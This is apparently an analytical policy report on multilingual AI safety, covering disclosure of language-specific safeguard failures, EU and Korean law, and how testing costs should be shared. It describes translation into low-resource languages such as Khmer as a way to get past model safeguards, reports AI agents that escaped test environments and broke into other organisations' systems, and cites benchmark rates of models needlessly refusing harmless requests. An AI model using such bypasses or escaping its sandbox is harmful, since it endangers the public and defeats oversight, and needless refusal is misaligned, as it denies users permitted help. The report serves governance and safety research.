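Governments and companies addressed sharing warnings in a declaration in November 2026. Emmanuel Macron's office published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch text lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. An earlier list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* had six states and ten companies, and the agency noted that others could still sign. Neither list includes Google, Tencent, the United States, China or Cambodia.

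The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but they are much more cautious about the details. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, incidents involving control of AI, and other signs of serious harm to come, and they see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The tester's discovery that a chatbot helps people make weapons when asked in Khmer might count as such a sign. A discovery that it gives Khmer speakers bad advice about medicines probably would not, unless many people had already been harmed.

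The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include stress-test results. This promise may turn out to be more useful for languages. If the format had a field for language, a clinic in Phnom Penh could look up how each model had done in Khmer. But the declaration does not mention languages, and the promise covers only the signatories' own evaluations, so the tester has no right to add hers.

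Governments also commit to offering confidential channels where whistleblowers, both employees and "other relevant stakeholders", can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An outside tester might qualify under that wording, but she would have to persuade a foreign government that a failure in one language was a systemic risk, and her own country has not signed the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration sets no deadlines and that the French group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

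### Open-weight models

A developer can fix a closed model for everyone who uses it, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a better version. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, makes the general point that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model once they are in circulation. A hospital in Phnom Penh that downloaded a model last year will keep the Khmer failure until it replaces its copy. If it has retrained that copy on its own records, it will have to retrain and test the new version too.

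Ordinary software has a similar problem, since people often fail to install updates. But software makers can usually notify customers or update their products automatically, while the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it or built something on a modified copy. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models and signed the Paris Call, could put a warning on a model's page, but people who copied the files and never returned to the page would not see it.

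Open-weight models make the tester's work easier. She can run one on her own computer or a rented one, repeat a request 300 times without risking a suspended account, and keep the exact version she tested. A second Khmer speaker can then repeat the test on the same files. The developer of a closed model may have changed it by then.

If a model is open, a capable attacker gains relatively little from a weak safeguard in Khmer, because people with the right skills can remove the safeguards altogether. Developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledge this risk. The failure matters more for ordinary users and for attackers without those skills. It also matters for deployers, who may have chosen the model believing its safeguards worked in Khmer. The developer can't contact all of them privately, so it has to tell them publicly, and it has little reason to wait for a repair that many copies will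 never receive.

### Publish or keep quiet?

A notice about a software flaw can name the product and the danger without explaining how to exploit the flaw. When a model's safeguards fail in a particular language, naming the model and the language gives readers almost everything they need to exploit the failure. This is a strong argument for keeping quiet while a closed model still gives useful help with weapons.

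Secrecy delays misuse less than it might seem to, though. Finding the Khmer failure took no special skill, and other Khmer speakers could come across it at any time. An attacker can also try a list of languages without waiting for someone to publish one. Meanwhile, deployers in Cambodia don't know they need a filter, and other developers don't know they should test their own models.

Private reports also leave the developer under little pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask researchers to stay silent about software flaws but set no deadline for fixing them. Tencent forbids publication until it has fixed the flaw, closed the report and given written permission. If a company never fixes a flaw in Khmer, a tester who follows its terms could have to stay silent indefinitely. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, which reviews 13 organisations, argues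 more generally that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public information makes possible.

The best time to publish a flaw depends mainly on who would get hurt. If a chatbot tells Khmer speakers that a toxic product is safe, publishing early protects them and helps attackers very little, so the tester should tell the developer and then quickly warn the public in Khmer. If the chatbot helps people make weapons, the victims could be anywhere and a public warning does little to protect them, so she should give the developer time to fix the flaw before she publishes.

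That time should have a limit. Stanford CRFM's example of a good disclosure policy includes a 45-day window. Retraining a model may take longer, but the developer could meanwhile add a filter, or block the most dangerous subjects in Khmer until it has something better. If it does neither, the tester could announce, without naming the language, that she reported a serious flaw on a certain date and that the company has not fixed it. This would break Anthropic's rule against revealing even that a flaw exists, if the rule covers harmful answers. Anyone who knew that she tested chatbots in Phnom Penh could also probably guess the language.

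## European law on languages and AI safety

The tester in Phnom Penh has to rely on a foreign company's goodwill, but since 2023 European law has required the largest social media platforms to report how many moderators they employ for each official EU language. A draft of the EU's code for advanced AI models included a request for developers to test in many languages, but the final version does not mention languages.

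### Facebook in Myanmar

In mid-2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar but no office or employees there, and few of its staff could read the users' language. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), by the business and human rights consultancy BSR, counted just over 60 "Burmese and Myanmar-focused" staff, or roughly one for every 300,000 users. Facebook planned to have 100 by the end of the year. The company commissioned and paid for the study, but BSR kept control of the contents.

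People in Myanmar told BSR that Facebook's rules were mostly fine but that the company did not enforce them well enough. Local groups had been raising concerns since 2012, and some were reporting harmful posts themselves. "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us," one person said, adding that they lacked the resources to do it.

Much of the hate speech was about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, hundreds of thousands of whom fled the country in 2017. In March 2018 the chair of a UN fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported. When the mission published its report that August, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018). BSR was more cautious, linking posts to offline violence but noting that nobody fully understood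 the relationship.

More moderators who read Burmese would have helped, but probably not enough. UN investigators later found that Myanmar's military had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya. They analysed 43 of these pages, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). A moderator who sees one post at a time could miss a coordinated campaign, even if she reads Burmese well. Hate speech has also continued since Facebook hired more Burmese readers. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 232 Facebook posts with actionable hate speech in a year of monitoring.

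BSR recommended that Facebook publish a separate enforcement report for Myanmar, because people there could learn nothing about their own country from the company's global figures. European lawmakers later required similar reporting by law.

### Counting moderators by language

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report every six months on the people they assign to moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise, and report the accuracy of automated moderation in each official language. No AI developer has to publish such accuracy figures for its safeguards.

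The first reports, in late 2023, showed large differences between languages. X, formerly Twitter, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one for Polish. It had moderators for 11 of the EU's 24 official languages and none for the rest, including Maltese. X's next report listed almost 20% fewer moderators, covering only seven official languages. Because X had to report these figures, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could cite both declines when it demanded more information from the company in May 2024.

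Article 42 does not require a platform to hire anyone, so a company can report that it has no Maltese-language moderators and still meet its reporting duty. Headcount is also a rough measure, since one good moderator with time to read may achieve more than five who are overworked or do not know Malta.

Comparing companies was difficult at first. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent data and no standard reporting structure. The European Commission has since introduced common templates, and platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026, according to the Commission. Researchers can now compare platforms much more easily, but it is too early to know whether this will lead platforms to hire more moderators for small languages.

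The duty also doesn't cover languages that many people in the EU speak but that are not official EU languages, such as Arabic and Turkish. X listed 12 moderators for Arabic in 2023, though the law did not require it to.

Article 34 comes closer to addressing cultural gaps by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess the serious risks their services create, taking into account "specific regional or linguistic aspects". A platform that ignored an insult known only in Malta could therefore face questions about its risk assessment as well as its staffing.

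The DSA does not cover every chatbot. It can apply to one built into a large platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok. A separate chatbot with a search function might count as a search engine. If so, its provider would have to consider linguistic risks under Article 34 once the chatbot had enough users. The provider would not have to publish staff figures by language, because that part of Article 42 covers only platforms.

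### The sentence that disappeared from the AI code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do so. A developer that refuses to sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

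Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds. For models that work in several languages, their third draft, published in March 2025, gave the example of "making best efforts to cover all major European languages", along with other languages the model supports (quoted in Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The draft acknowledged that some risks, such as those involving programming, might be best tested in English. It also asked developers to work, where relevant, with experts and members of the public who were "appropriately remunerated".

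This was weaker than China's rule that test questions should cover every supported language, because it called only for best efforts and gave language as one example of how to match real use. It was still much more specific than the New Delhi commitments. Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, might not have counted as a "major" language, but it would have been covered if the model supported it, as would Arabic and Khmer.

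Some commenters wanted the draft to require less multilingual testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the drafters to limit multilingual tests to languages that the developer claims to support. It argued that developers lacked good tools for measuring serious risks outside English and that the industry should develop such tests together. Developers do lack these tools, but the proposal would have let them reduce their duty to test by claiming to support fewer languages.

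The final code, published in July 2025, went further than the paper had asked by including no duty to test in any human language, supported or not, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. It also drops the reference to paying outside participants. The text contains no explanation for either change. Lobbying may have played a part, but the drafters also shortened the code considerably. The code is officially available only in English, and the institute's translations were made by AI.

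### Could the general wording cover languages anyway?

The code still requires tests to "match the expected use context" of a model. Its examples of context are software and tools, but Polish is clearly part of the context for a model that millions of people use in Polish. When testing, developers must also match the ability of likely attackers to get dangerous help from the model. An attacker who can use a translation app can try Maltese or Khmer, so a developer that tests only in English arguably falls short.

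The industry's own advice could strengthen this argument. Developers must use "state-of-the-art" tests, which the code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include some of the companies that signed the code, recommended testing in several languages with native speakers. If those companies accept this advice as good practice, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, could reasonably ask why they do not follow it.

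A developer could reply that the drafters considered a language duty and took it out. The AI Office would then have to argue that the drafters removed only an example and left the broader duty in place. The code's introduction supports that reading, because it tells signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. But a regulator would have a much easier case if the sentence were still in the code.

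### What the code requires of developers

Before releasing a model, a developer must have it tested by independent outsiders as well as its own staff. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, technical skill and good information security, but they don't need to know any particular language, so a developer can meet the requirement with an English-speaking laboratory. It can also go ahead without outside testers if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Nor does it need outside testers for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

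The rules for testing after release would help someone like the tester in Phnom Penh more. Developers must normally give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow certain rules, so they presumably could not suspend an evaluator's account because of the tests. They also may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse. Anthropic and OpenAI set no such limit in their disclosure terms for software flaws.

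However, the developer chooses the evaluators by criteria it writes and publishes. The tester could apply, but the developer might prefer a well-known laboratory. If the developer turns her down, the promise not to retaliate may not protect her.

The code requires a developer that finds an unacceptable systemic risk to reduce it and assess the model again before going ahead. Where necessary, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These duties also apply to a flaw that appears only in Maltese, if it creates a systemic risk.

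Many language flaws will not meet that condition. The code names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for others too, but a risk counts only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. A model's failure to recognise an ethnic slur would rarely qualify.

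*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, argued that the draft's focus on advanced abilities excluded risks to fundamental rights, such as bias, that the Act itself recognises. The final code lists non-discrimination among the subjects developers should draw on when looking for risks, but it keeps the condition about advanced abilities, so most cultural gaps remain outside its strictest rules.

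### When a developer has to report

The code sets deadlines for telling the AI Office about serious incidents in which a model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

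The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. If a Maltese newspaper reports that someone died after following a chatbot's advice, a company with no Maltese reader may take months to find out, and its ten days to report the death will not start until then. The code directs developers to check media reports, police reports and social media, and to tell users where to report incidents, but it does not specify in which languages.

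A dangerous answer that has not hurt anyone is at most a "near miss". It can require a developer to update its risk assessment, but it has no reporting deadline of its own. If the tester in Phnom Penh finds that a model helps with weapons when asked in Khmer, her discovery alone does not trigger any of the four reporting deadlines.

The AI Office can learn about language gaps in another way. A developer must send it a report on each new model with all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. Five examples are too few to show how a model does in a small language. If a test covered the 24 official languages equally, the chance that the five included at least one in Maltese would be

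1 − (23/24)⁵ ≈ 0.19

The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it could ask for scores by language. The public might not see those scores, because the code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

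For small languages, the Commission's power to evaluate models may matter more than the fines. The Commission employs translators for all the EU's official languages, so it can find someone to read answers in Maltese more easily than most developers can. It could also pair a translator with a chemist. If they found that a model gave real help with weapons in Maltese, the Commission could act on that danger without a rule that mentions languages.

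The Commission has not yet used its powers in this way. Its first known inquiries were requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. In remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, mentioned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" but not languages.

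According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. As of 6 December, it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing. That dispute matters less for language gaps, because most of them affect models already in public use.

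### Maltese, Arabic and Khmer

The AI Act also applies to developers outside the EU, as the British industry association techUK (2025) points out, so a flaw in an American or Chinese model can fall under it. Whether a flaw is covered depends more on the kind of harm than on the language. The DSA's staffing rule, by contrast, depends entirely on the language.

| | DSA staff figures | Chatbot helps with weapons | Chatbot gives dangerous health advice |
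|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | Required | Covered | Probably only after serious harm |
| Arabic spoken in the EU | Not required | Covered | Probably only after serious harm |
| Khmer spoken in Cambodia | Not required | Covered if the model is on the EU market | Doubtful, even after serious harm |

The second column applies to very large platforms and the other two to developers of the most advanced models.

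The weapons column is the same for all three languages because an attacker in Paris can use any of them, so the EU has a good reason to care about a language that few of its residents speak. If the developer retrained a closed model to fix the flaw, Cambodians would benefit too. But the developer could instead comply by blocking Khmer requests only in the EU, which would leave the flaw in place everywhere else.

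Bad health advice mainly endangers the language's own speakers, so a chatbot that wrongly tells Maltese speakers that a product is safe could hurt many people in a small country without having a significant impact on the EU market. The developer would probably have no duty under the code to look for this flaw in advance, but if someone died, it would have to report the death. The code does not expressly limit this reporting duty to deaths in the EU, but the AI Office would be unlikely to pursue a case in which both the user and the harm were in Cambodia.

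A safety test in standard Arabic may reveal little about how an AI system behaves in Moroccan or Algerian Arabic, which many Arabic speakers in the EU use every day. Neither law requires a company to test the spoken varieties, although Article 34 of the DSA gives the Commission some grounds to ask a large platform about them.

Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to select job applicants, must reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of their intended use. A company selling a hiring tool in Malta could hardly satisfy this with American data alone. But the duty falls on the maker of the finished system, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk. In 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

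### South Korea and the limits of a smaller market

The EU can make demands of foreign developers partly because few want to lose access to its market of about 450 million people. South Korea has only about 52 million people, but its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign providers with no office in the country must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, an exceptional amount, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

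The Act does not expressly require anyone to test a model in Korean, but South Korea could use the same legal structure to add such a duty. The local representative would also help a Korean user who found a language gap, because the government would have someone in the country to contact about it.

Enforcing such a duty would be harder. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even the EU's fixed limit of €15 million is several hundred times higher. One careful round of tests with native speakers might cost a developer more than the Korean maximum, so the fine alone would give it little reason to comply.

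South Korea's market gives it more influence over developers than the fine alone would. OpenAI said in 2025 that the country had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States, so the company would be reluctant to lose that market. If Cambodia passed the same law with the same fine, a developer with few paying customers there might find it cheaper to block the country than to test in Khmer.

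## Arguments for giving the duty to each party

Cambodia can do little to make a foreign company test its model in Khmer, and few other governments have tried to require such tests in their own languages. As a result, whoever is willing does much of the work. The table shows who now does each of the five tasks in languages other than English, whether a law requires them to, and who pays.

| Party | Find | Judge | Report | Repair | Check the repair | Legal duty | Who pays now |
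|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | In China, if they offer a public service; in the EU, for the gravest risks of the most advanced models | Developers |
| Deployers | Some do | Some do | Some do | Filters and instructions only, unless the model is open-weight | Some do | In China, if they offer a public service | Deployers |
| Local testers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open-weight copies only | Rarely | None | Often the testers or their employers, sometimes governments or charities |
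| Safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often without naming the model | No | Not so far | Usually none | Taxpayers |
| Regulators | In China | In China | They receive reports | They can order repairs in China and the EU | In China | They have powers more than duties | Taxpayers |

The legal duties are weaker than they look, because neither China's standard nor the EU's code sets a minimum for any single language.

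### Developers and the cheapest way to prevent harm

A company that releases a model able to answer in Hausa creates the risk and earns money from Hausa speakers. It is also the only party that can retrain a closed model. Economists would add that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent it most cheaply. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic analyses tend to find that AI developers fit this description. Companies that use the models can do less to prevent harm as the models become more autonomous, or if the developer knows much more about the models than they do.

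The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows what can go wrong without such a duty. In his model, two parties' efforts add up, and each party works until a little more effort would cost it more than it gains:

v · P′(x) = c

Here x is the total effort, P′(x) is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance that the system works, v is what a working system is worth to a party, and c is that party's cost per unit of effort. The party with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work, even if another party could do it for less.

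Suppose a unit of safety work costs a developer 1 and a group of volunteers in Kano 2, and a safe chatbot is worth 1 to the developer and 6 to the volunteers. The ratio of value to cost is 1 for the developer and 3 for the volunteers, so the volunteers do all the work, at twice the cost. If the developer had to pay a fine of 6 whenever the chatbot failed, a safe chatbot would be worth 7 to it. It would then do the work itself, and do more than the volunteers had.

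The party that can do the work at the lowest cost varies by task. The developer of a closed model can repair it most cheaply, but a Hausa speaker can judge a Hausa insult better and for less money. The developer can still bear the cost by hiring people. Anthropic already pays workers through outside platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and run adversarial tests. Hiring gives a company local knowledge but not the authority to settle local disputes. If Thai reviewers disagree about whether criticism of the royal family is harmful, paying them does not strengthen a foreign company's claim to decide.

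A law could also divide responsibility between developers and deployers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which does this according to relative fault in certain discrimination cases. A similar rule for language flaws could hold the careless deployer of a Hausa health app responsible without excusing the developer of the underlying model. But someone would have to prove where the failure came from, and a deployer usually can't separate the effects of the developer's training from those of its filters.

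### Would developers drop small languages?

A common objection to heavy duties on developers is that they would stop serving languages with few users. Much of the cost of testing a language doesn't depend on how many people use it. If a round of tests cost $50,000, that would be half a cent per user for a language with 10 million users, but $5 per user for one with 10,000. A developer that earns less than $5 per user from the smaller language would save money by dropping it, and its speakers would lose a useful tool because of a rule meant to protect them.

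Dropping a language is hard, though. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives test results for 15 languages but notes that Claude works in most of the world's languages that use Unicode, the standard way of encoding text on computers. If Anthropic removed Yoruba from the page, Claude would still answer in Yoruba. To stop this, the company would have to detect and block Yoruba, which would take work and lose customers.

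A developer that wants to avoid a duty is more likely to take a language off its official list than to stop serving it. Applying the duty to every language in which a model works well would close this loophole, but blocking a language would then be the only way to avoid the duty, so developers would be somewhat more likely to do it.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly withdrawn a language because of a safety duty. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any existing duty would cost a developer much in a small language. The objection is strongest against a rule that demands a high pass mark in every language at the developer's expense, and much weaker against a duty to run a modest test and publish the result, especially if someone else helps to pay.

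### Local testers have knowledge but no control

Local testers notice problems that others miss. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three outside researchers who were native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai checked 945 translated requests. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the set. The set was supposed to consist of native translations, and other researchers had already used it to compare models.

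Language models can now do some of this work. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used them to turn English requests into harmful and harmless test questions in up to 60 languages, with local groups and events filled in. Fluent safety experts then reviewed samples in 11 of the languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Each language had only one or two reviewers, and some of the disputed requests were harmful only in certain situations. Still, the result suggests that local people's time is most useful for deciding what a model should be allowed to say.

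Local testers also have a claim to legitimacy, because the people who live with a rule about insults or religion should help write it. But a few testers can't represent a whole community, and the annotators in Singapore's regional work disagreed about many cultural cases. Whoever chooses and pays the testers can also influence what they conclude.

Paying testers would address the complaint about unpaid labour but would not give them any control over a closed model. A legal duty on testers would make little sense, because volunteers can stop at any time and can't fix the flaws themselves. It would be more useful to give them rights, such as payment, a protected account and an answer from the developer.

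### Safety institutes and the languages they leave out

Safety institutes have public funding, and some can handle secret material. The Frontier Model Forum expects a growing need for shared facilities that test models for dangerous abilities in many languages and strictly control who can see the questions. Sharing would save scarce experts' time, because a chemist who reads Tamil, for example, could be vetted once and then test several companies' models.

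Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for tests of a rich company's product. Governments could charge developers a fee, as many medicines regulators do. The institute would still choose the experts, so the developer would have less influence over the result than if it hired them itself.

Covering every language is a harder problem. The international network has ten members, while people speak more than 7,000 languages. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Niger, and neither country belongs to the network. Kurdish speakers live mainly in Türkiye, Iraq, Iran and Syria, so no single government represents them all. Some of these governments have at times restricted its use.

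An institute can test in a language without being in a country where most of its speakers live. Canada's institute, for example, tested in Cantonese and Farsi. Testing from another country works fairly well for language gaps but less well for cultural ones, as Canada's institute found when it judged Hong Kong Cantonese by Canadian law. Members of the network could cover many more languages by hiring speakers who live abroad, but they would need people in Nigeria or Niger to judge many of the harms that matter there.

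### Regulators, small markets and political harm

Only a regulator can force an unwilling company to test or repair a model, but a small country has little leverage. Several small countries could adopt the same test and threaten to act together, much as EU members do. They would need to agree on the rules, and a developer could still decide that their combined markets were not worth the cost. They could also rely on repairs made for a larger market, but only for dangers that also occur there.

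Regulators may also use safety rules to control speech. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the advocacy group Freedom House that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove speech the authorities dislike.

If regulators had no role, a foreign company would choose what people may ask, which would not be neutral either. A law can limit the power of both companies and governments by requiring tests and published results without letting officials write the list of political harms. It could also require developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless questions, which would reveal some censorship. A government that wants censorship won't pass such a law, so this protection works only where courts, journalists or voters can already restrain the state.

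### Why large languages should help pay for small ones

If an attacker will use whichever language has the weakest safeguard, everyone's protection is only as good as the protection in that language. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes "weakest-link" public goods of this kind, in which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Ordinary public goods depend on the sum of all contributions, and "best-shot" goods depend on the largest one.

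A simple example shows why this matters for funding. Two organisations each look after the safeguards in one language. The chance of stopping the attacker is

1 − e^(−x)

where x is the lower of the two amounts they spend. Stopping the attack is worth 100 to the first organisation, which serves a large language, and 2 to the second, which serves a small one. Each unit of spending costs 1.

The second organisation stops at x = ln 2, or about 0.7, because further spending would cost more than it gained. At that level, the attacker fails half the time. The first organisation is willing to spend more, but extra work on its own language achieves nothing while the other language stays weak, so it also stops at 0.7.

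The best level for the two together is x = ln(102/2), or about 3.9, which would stop the attacker 98% of the time. Raising both languages to that level would cost about 6.5 more than the organisations spend now. The first organisation alone would gain 48 (100 × 0.48), so it would benefit even if it paid the full cost, including the work on a language none of its users speak.

Hirshleifer was more optimistic about weakest-link goods, finding that people tend to underfund them less than ordinary public goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people leave the work to others least often with weakest-link goods and most often with best-shot goods. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, explains that countries provide weakest-link goods efficiently if they have the same preferences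 and income, but that when they differ, the weaker ones need help. Languages differ greatly in the money and skilled reviewers available to them, so Hirshleifer's result probably does not apply to them.

Sandler warns that richer parties may each wait for another to help. If ten large developers would all benefit from better safeguards in Javanese, for example, each may leave the others to pay. Donations are therefore likely to fall short, which is a good reason for a common fund with fixed contributions. Sandler suggests that global institutions, partnerships or a dominant country could support the weakest links.

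Finding a flaw is closer to a best-shot good, because one good test in Hausa can help Hausa speakers everywhere. Nigeria and Niger therefore each have a reason to leave the test to the other. A common fund could avoid this problem by paying one team to test each language and share the results.

The weakest-link case also limits the cheapest-preventer principle. Varian notes that the principle holds only in special circumstances, such as when safety depends on the sum of the parties' efforts. When safety needs both parties, neglect by one can undo the other's work. If a developer fully compensated a deployer for every failure, the deployer would have no financial reason to do its part, such as listing toxic local products. Varian proposes a standard of care for each party, with liability only for those who fall below it.

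The argument for shared funding has limits. An attacker who can no longer get harmful answers in Javanese may switch to the next least protected language, so a fund would have to improve safety in many languages at once to achieve much. It could skip languages in which models can't yet give attackers useful help. Some safety training also carries over from one language to another. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Neuwinger and colleagues found nearly as much improvement in languages they had left out of training as in those they included.

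The weakest-link argument applies only to harms that can cross languages. A French speaker is no safer when a chatbot gives better health advice in Javanese. Shared funding for such improvements has to be justified by fairness to Javanese speakers or by what a company owes its own users.

### The proposal by Lucas and colleagues

In a position paper from a leading machine learning conference, Lucas and colleagues argue that developers can't protect speakers of small languages by technical means alone. These speakers face a "dual curse" because models give them more harmful answers and less useful ones. They propose teaching models about safety during their main training, letting affected communities define local harms, and measuring both dangerous answers and needless refusals in each language.

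Their technical argument is that safety training added at the end works poorly in low-resource languages. Before this training, an early Llama model gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). Afterwards, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to reward models, which score answers during training. The reward models chose the better of two answers in low-resource languages only 49–50% of the time, about the same as chance.

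Much of this evidence is old. The paper's headline figures come from a 2024 study of GPT-4, in which harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. The paper's opening example names GPT-5 but cites the same study, which predates GPT-5.

Newer results suggest that late training can work if developers have the right examples. Neuwinger and colleagues retrained a small model, Olmo 3, on examples in many languages and cut its rate of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.3%. But its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, and a further round of training lowered them only to 19.8%. The result weakens Lucas and colleagues' case against late training but strongly supports their demand to measure both kinds of error.

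The social part of the proposal depends much less on the old figures. Lucas and colleagues want universal rules for harms such as weapons instructions and child sexual abuse material, and want communities to decide about local harms such as caste insults. Communities could allow researchers to use their data but forbid commercial use, or refuse both. Lucas and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data. Giving communities this control respects people's wishes, but a community that refuses to share its data may make it harder for developers to protect its members.

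The proposal gives every party something to do. Developers would publish results by language and invite independent audits, regulators would require this reporting, and civil society groups would document failures and learn to run audits themselves. Developers and regulators would both support local reviewers, but the proposal doesn't specify how they would split the cost. Training would start in about 20 widely used languages and testing in 20 to 25, so many of the languages with the fewest users would have to wait.

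### Will better models close the gap anyway?

Some people expect the problem to shrink even if no one is given a special duty to fix it. If safeguards fail because a model understands Yoruba badly, a model that understands it as well as English should be equally safe in both. Lucas and colleagues reject this view, partly because tests in English would mostly detect improvements in English.

The best models now understand other languages almost as well as English. Anthropic reports each model's score on a knowledge exam as a percentage of that model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%, so the size of the remaining gap depends on which model people use. The exam doesn't test what either model will refuse to do.

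Neuwinger and colleagues tested safety by giving open models 200 harmful requests in English and in translation. They also measured how often the models refused similar but harmless requests. An automated judge graded the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
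| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Qwen3.5 shows that a model can be about as safe in translation as in English without refusing too much. Olmo is slightly larger, yet its safeguards failed far more often outside English, so size alone does not determine how safe a model is in other languages. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has to pass China's safety test, so Qwen's success does not show that duties are unnecessary.

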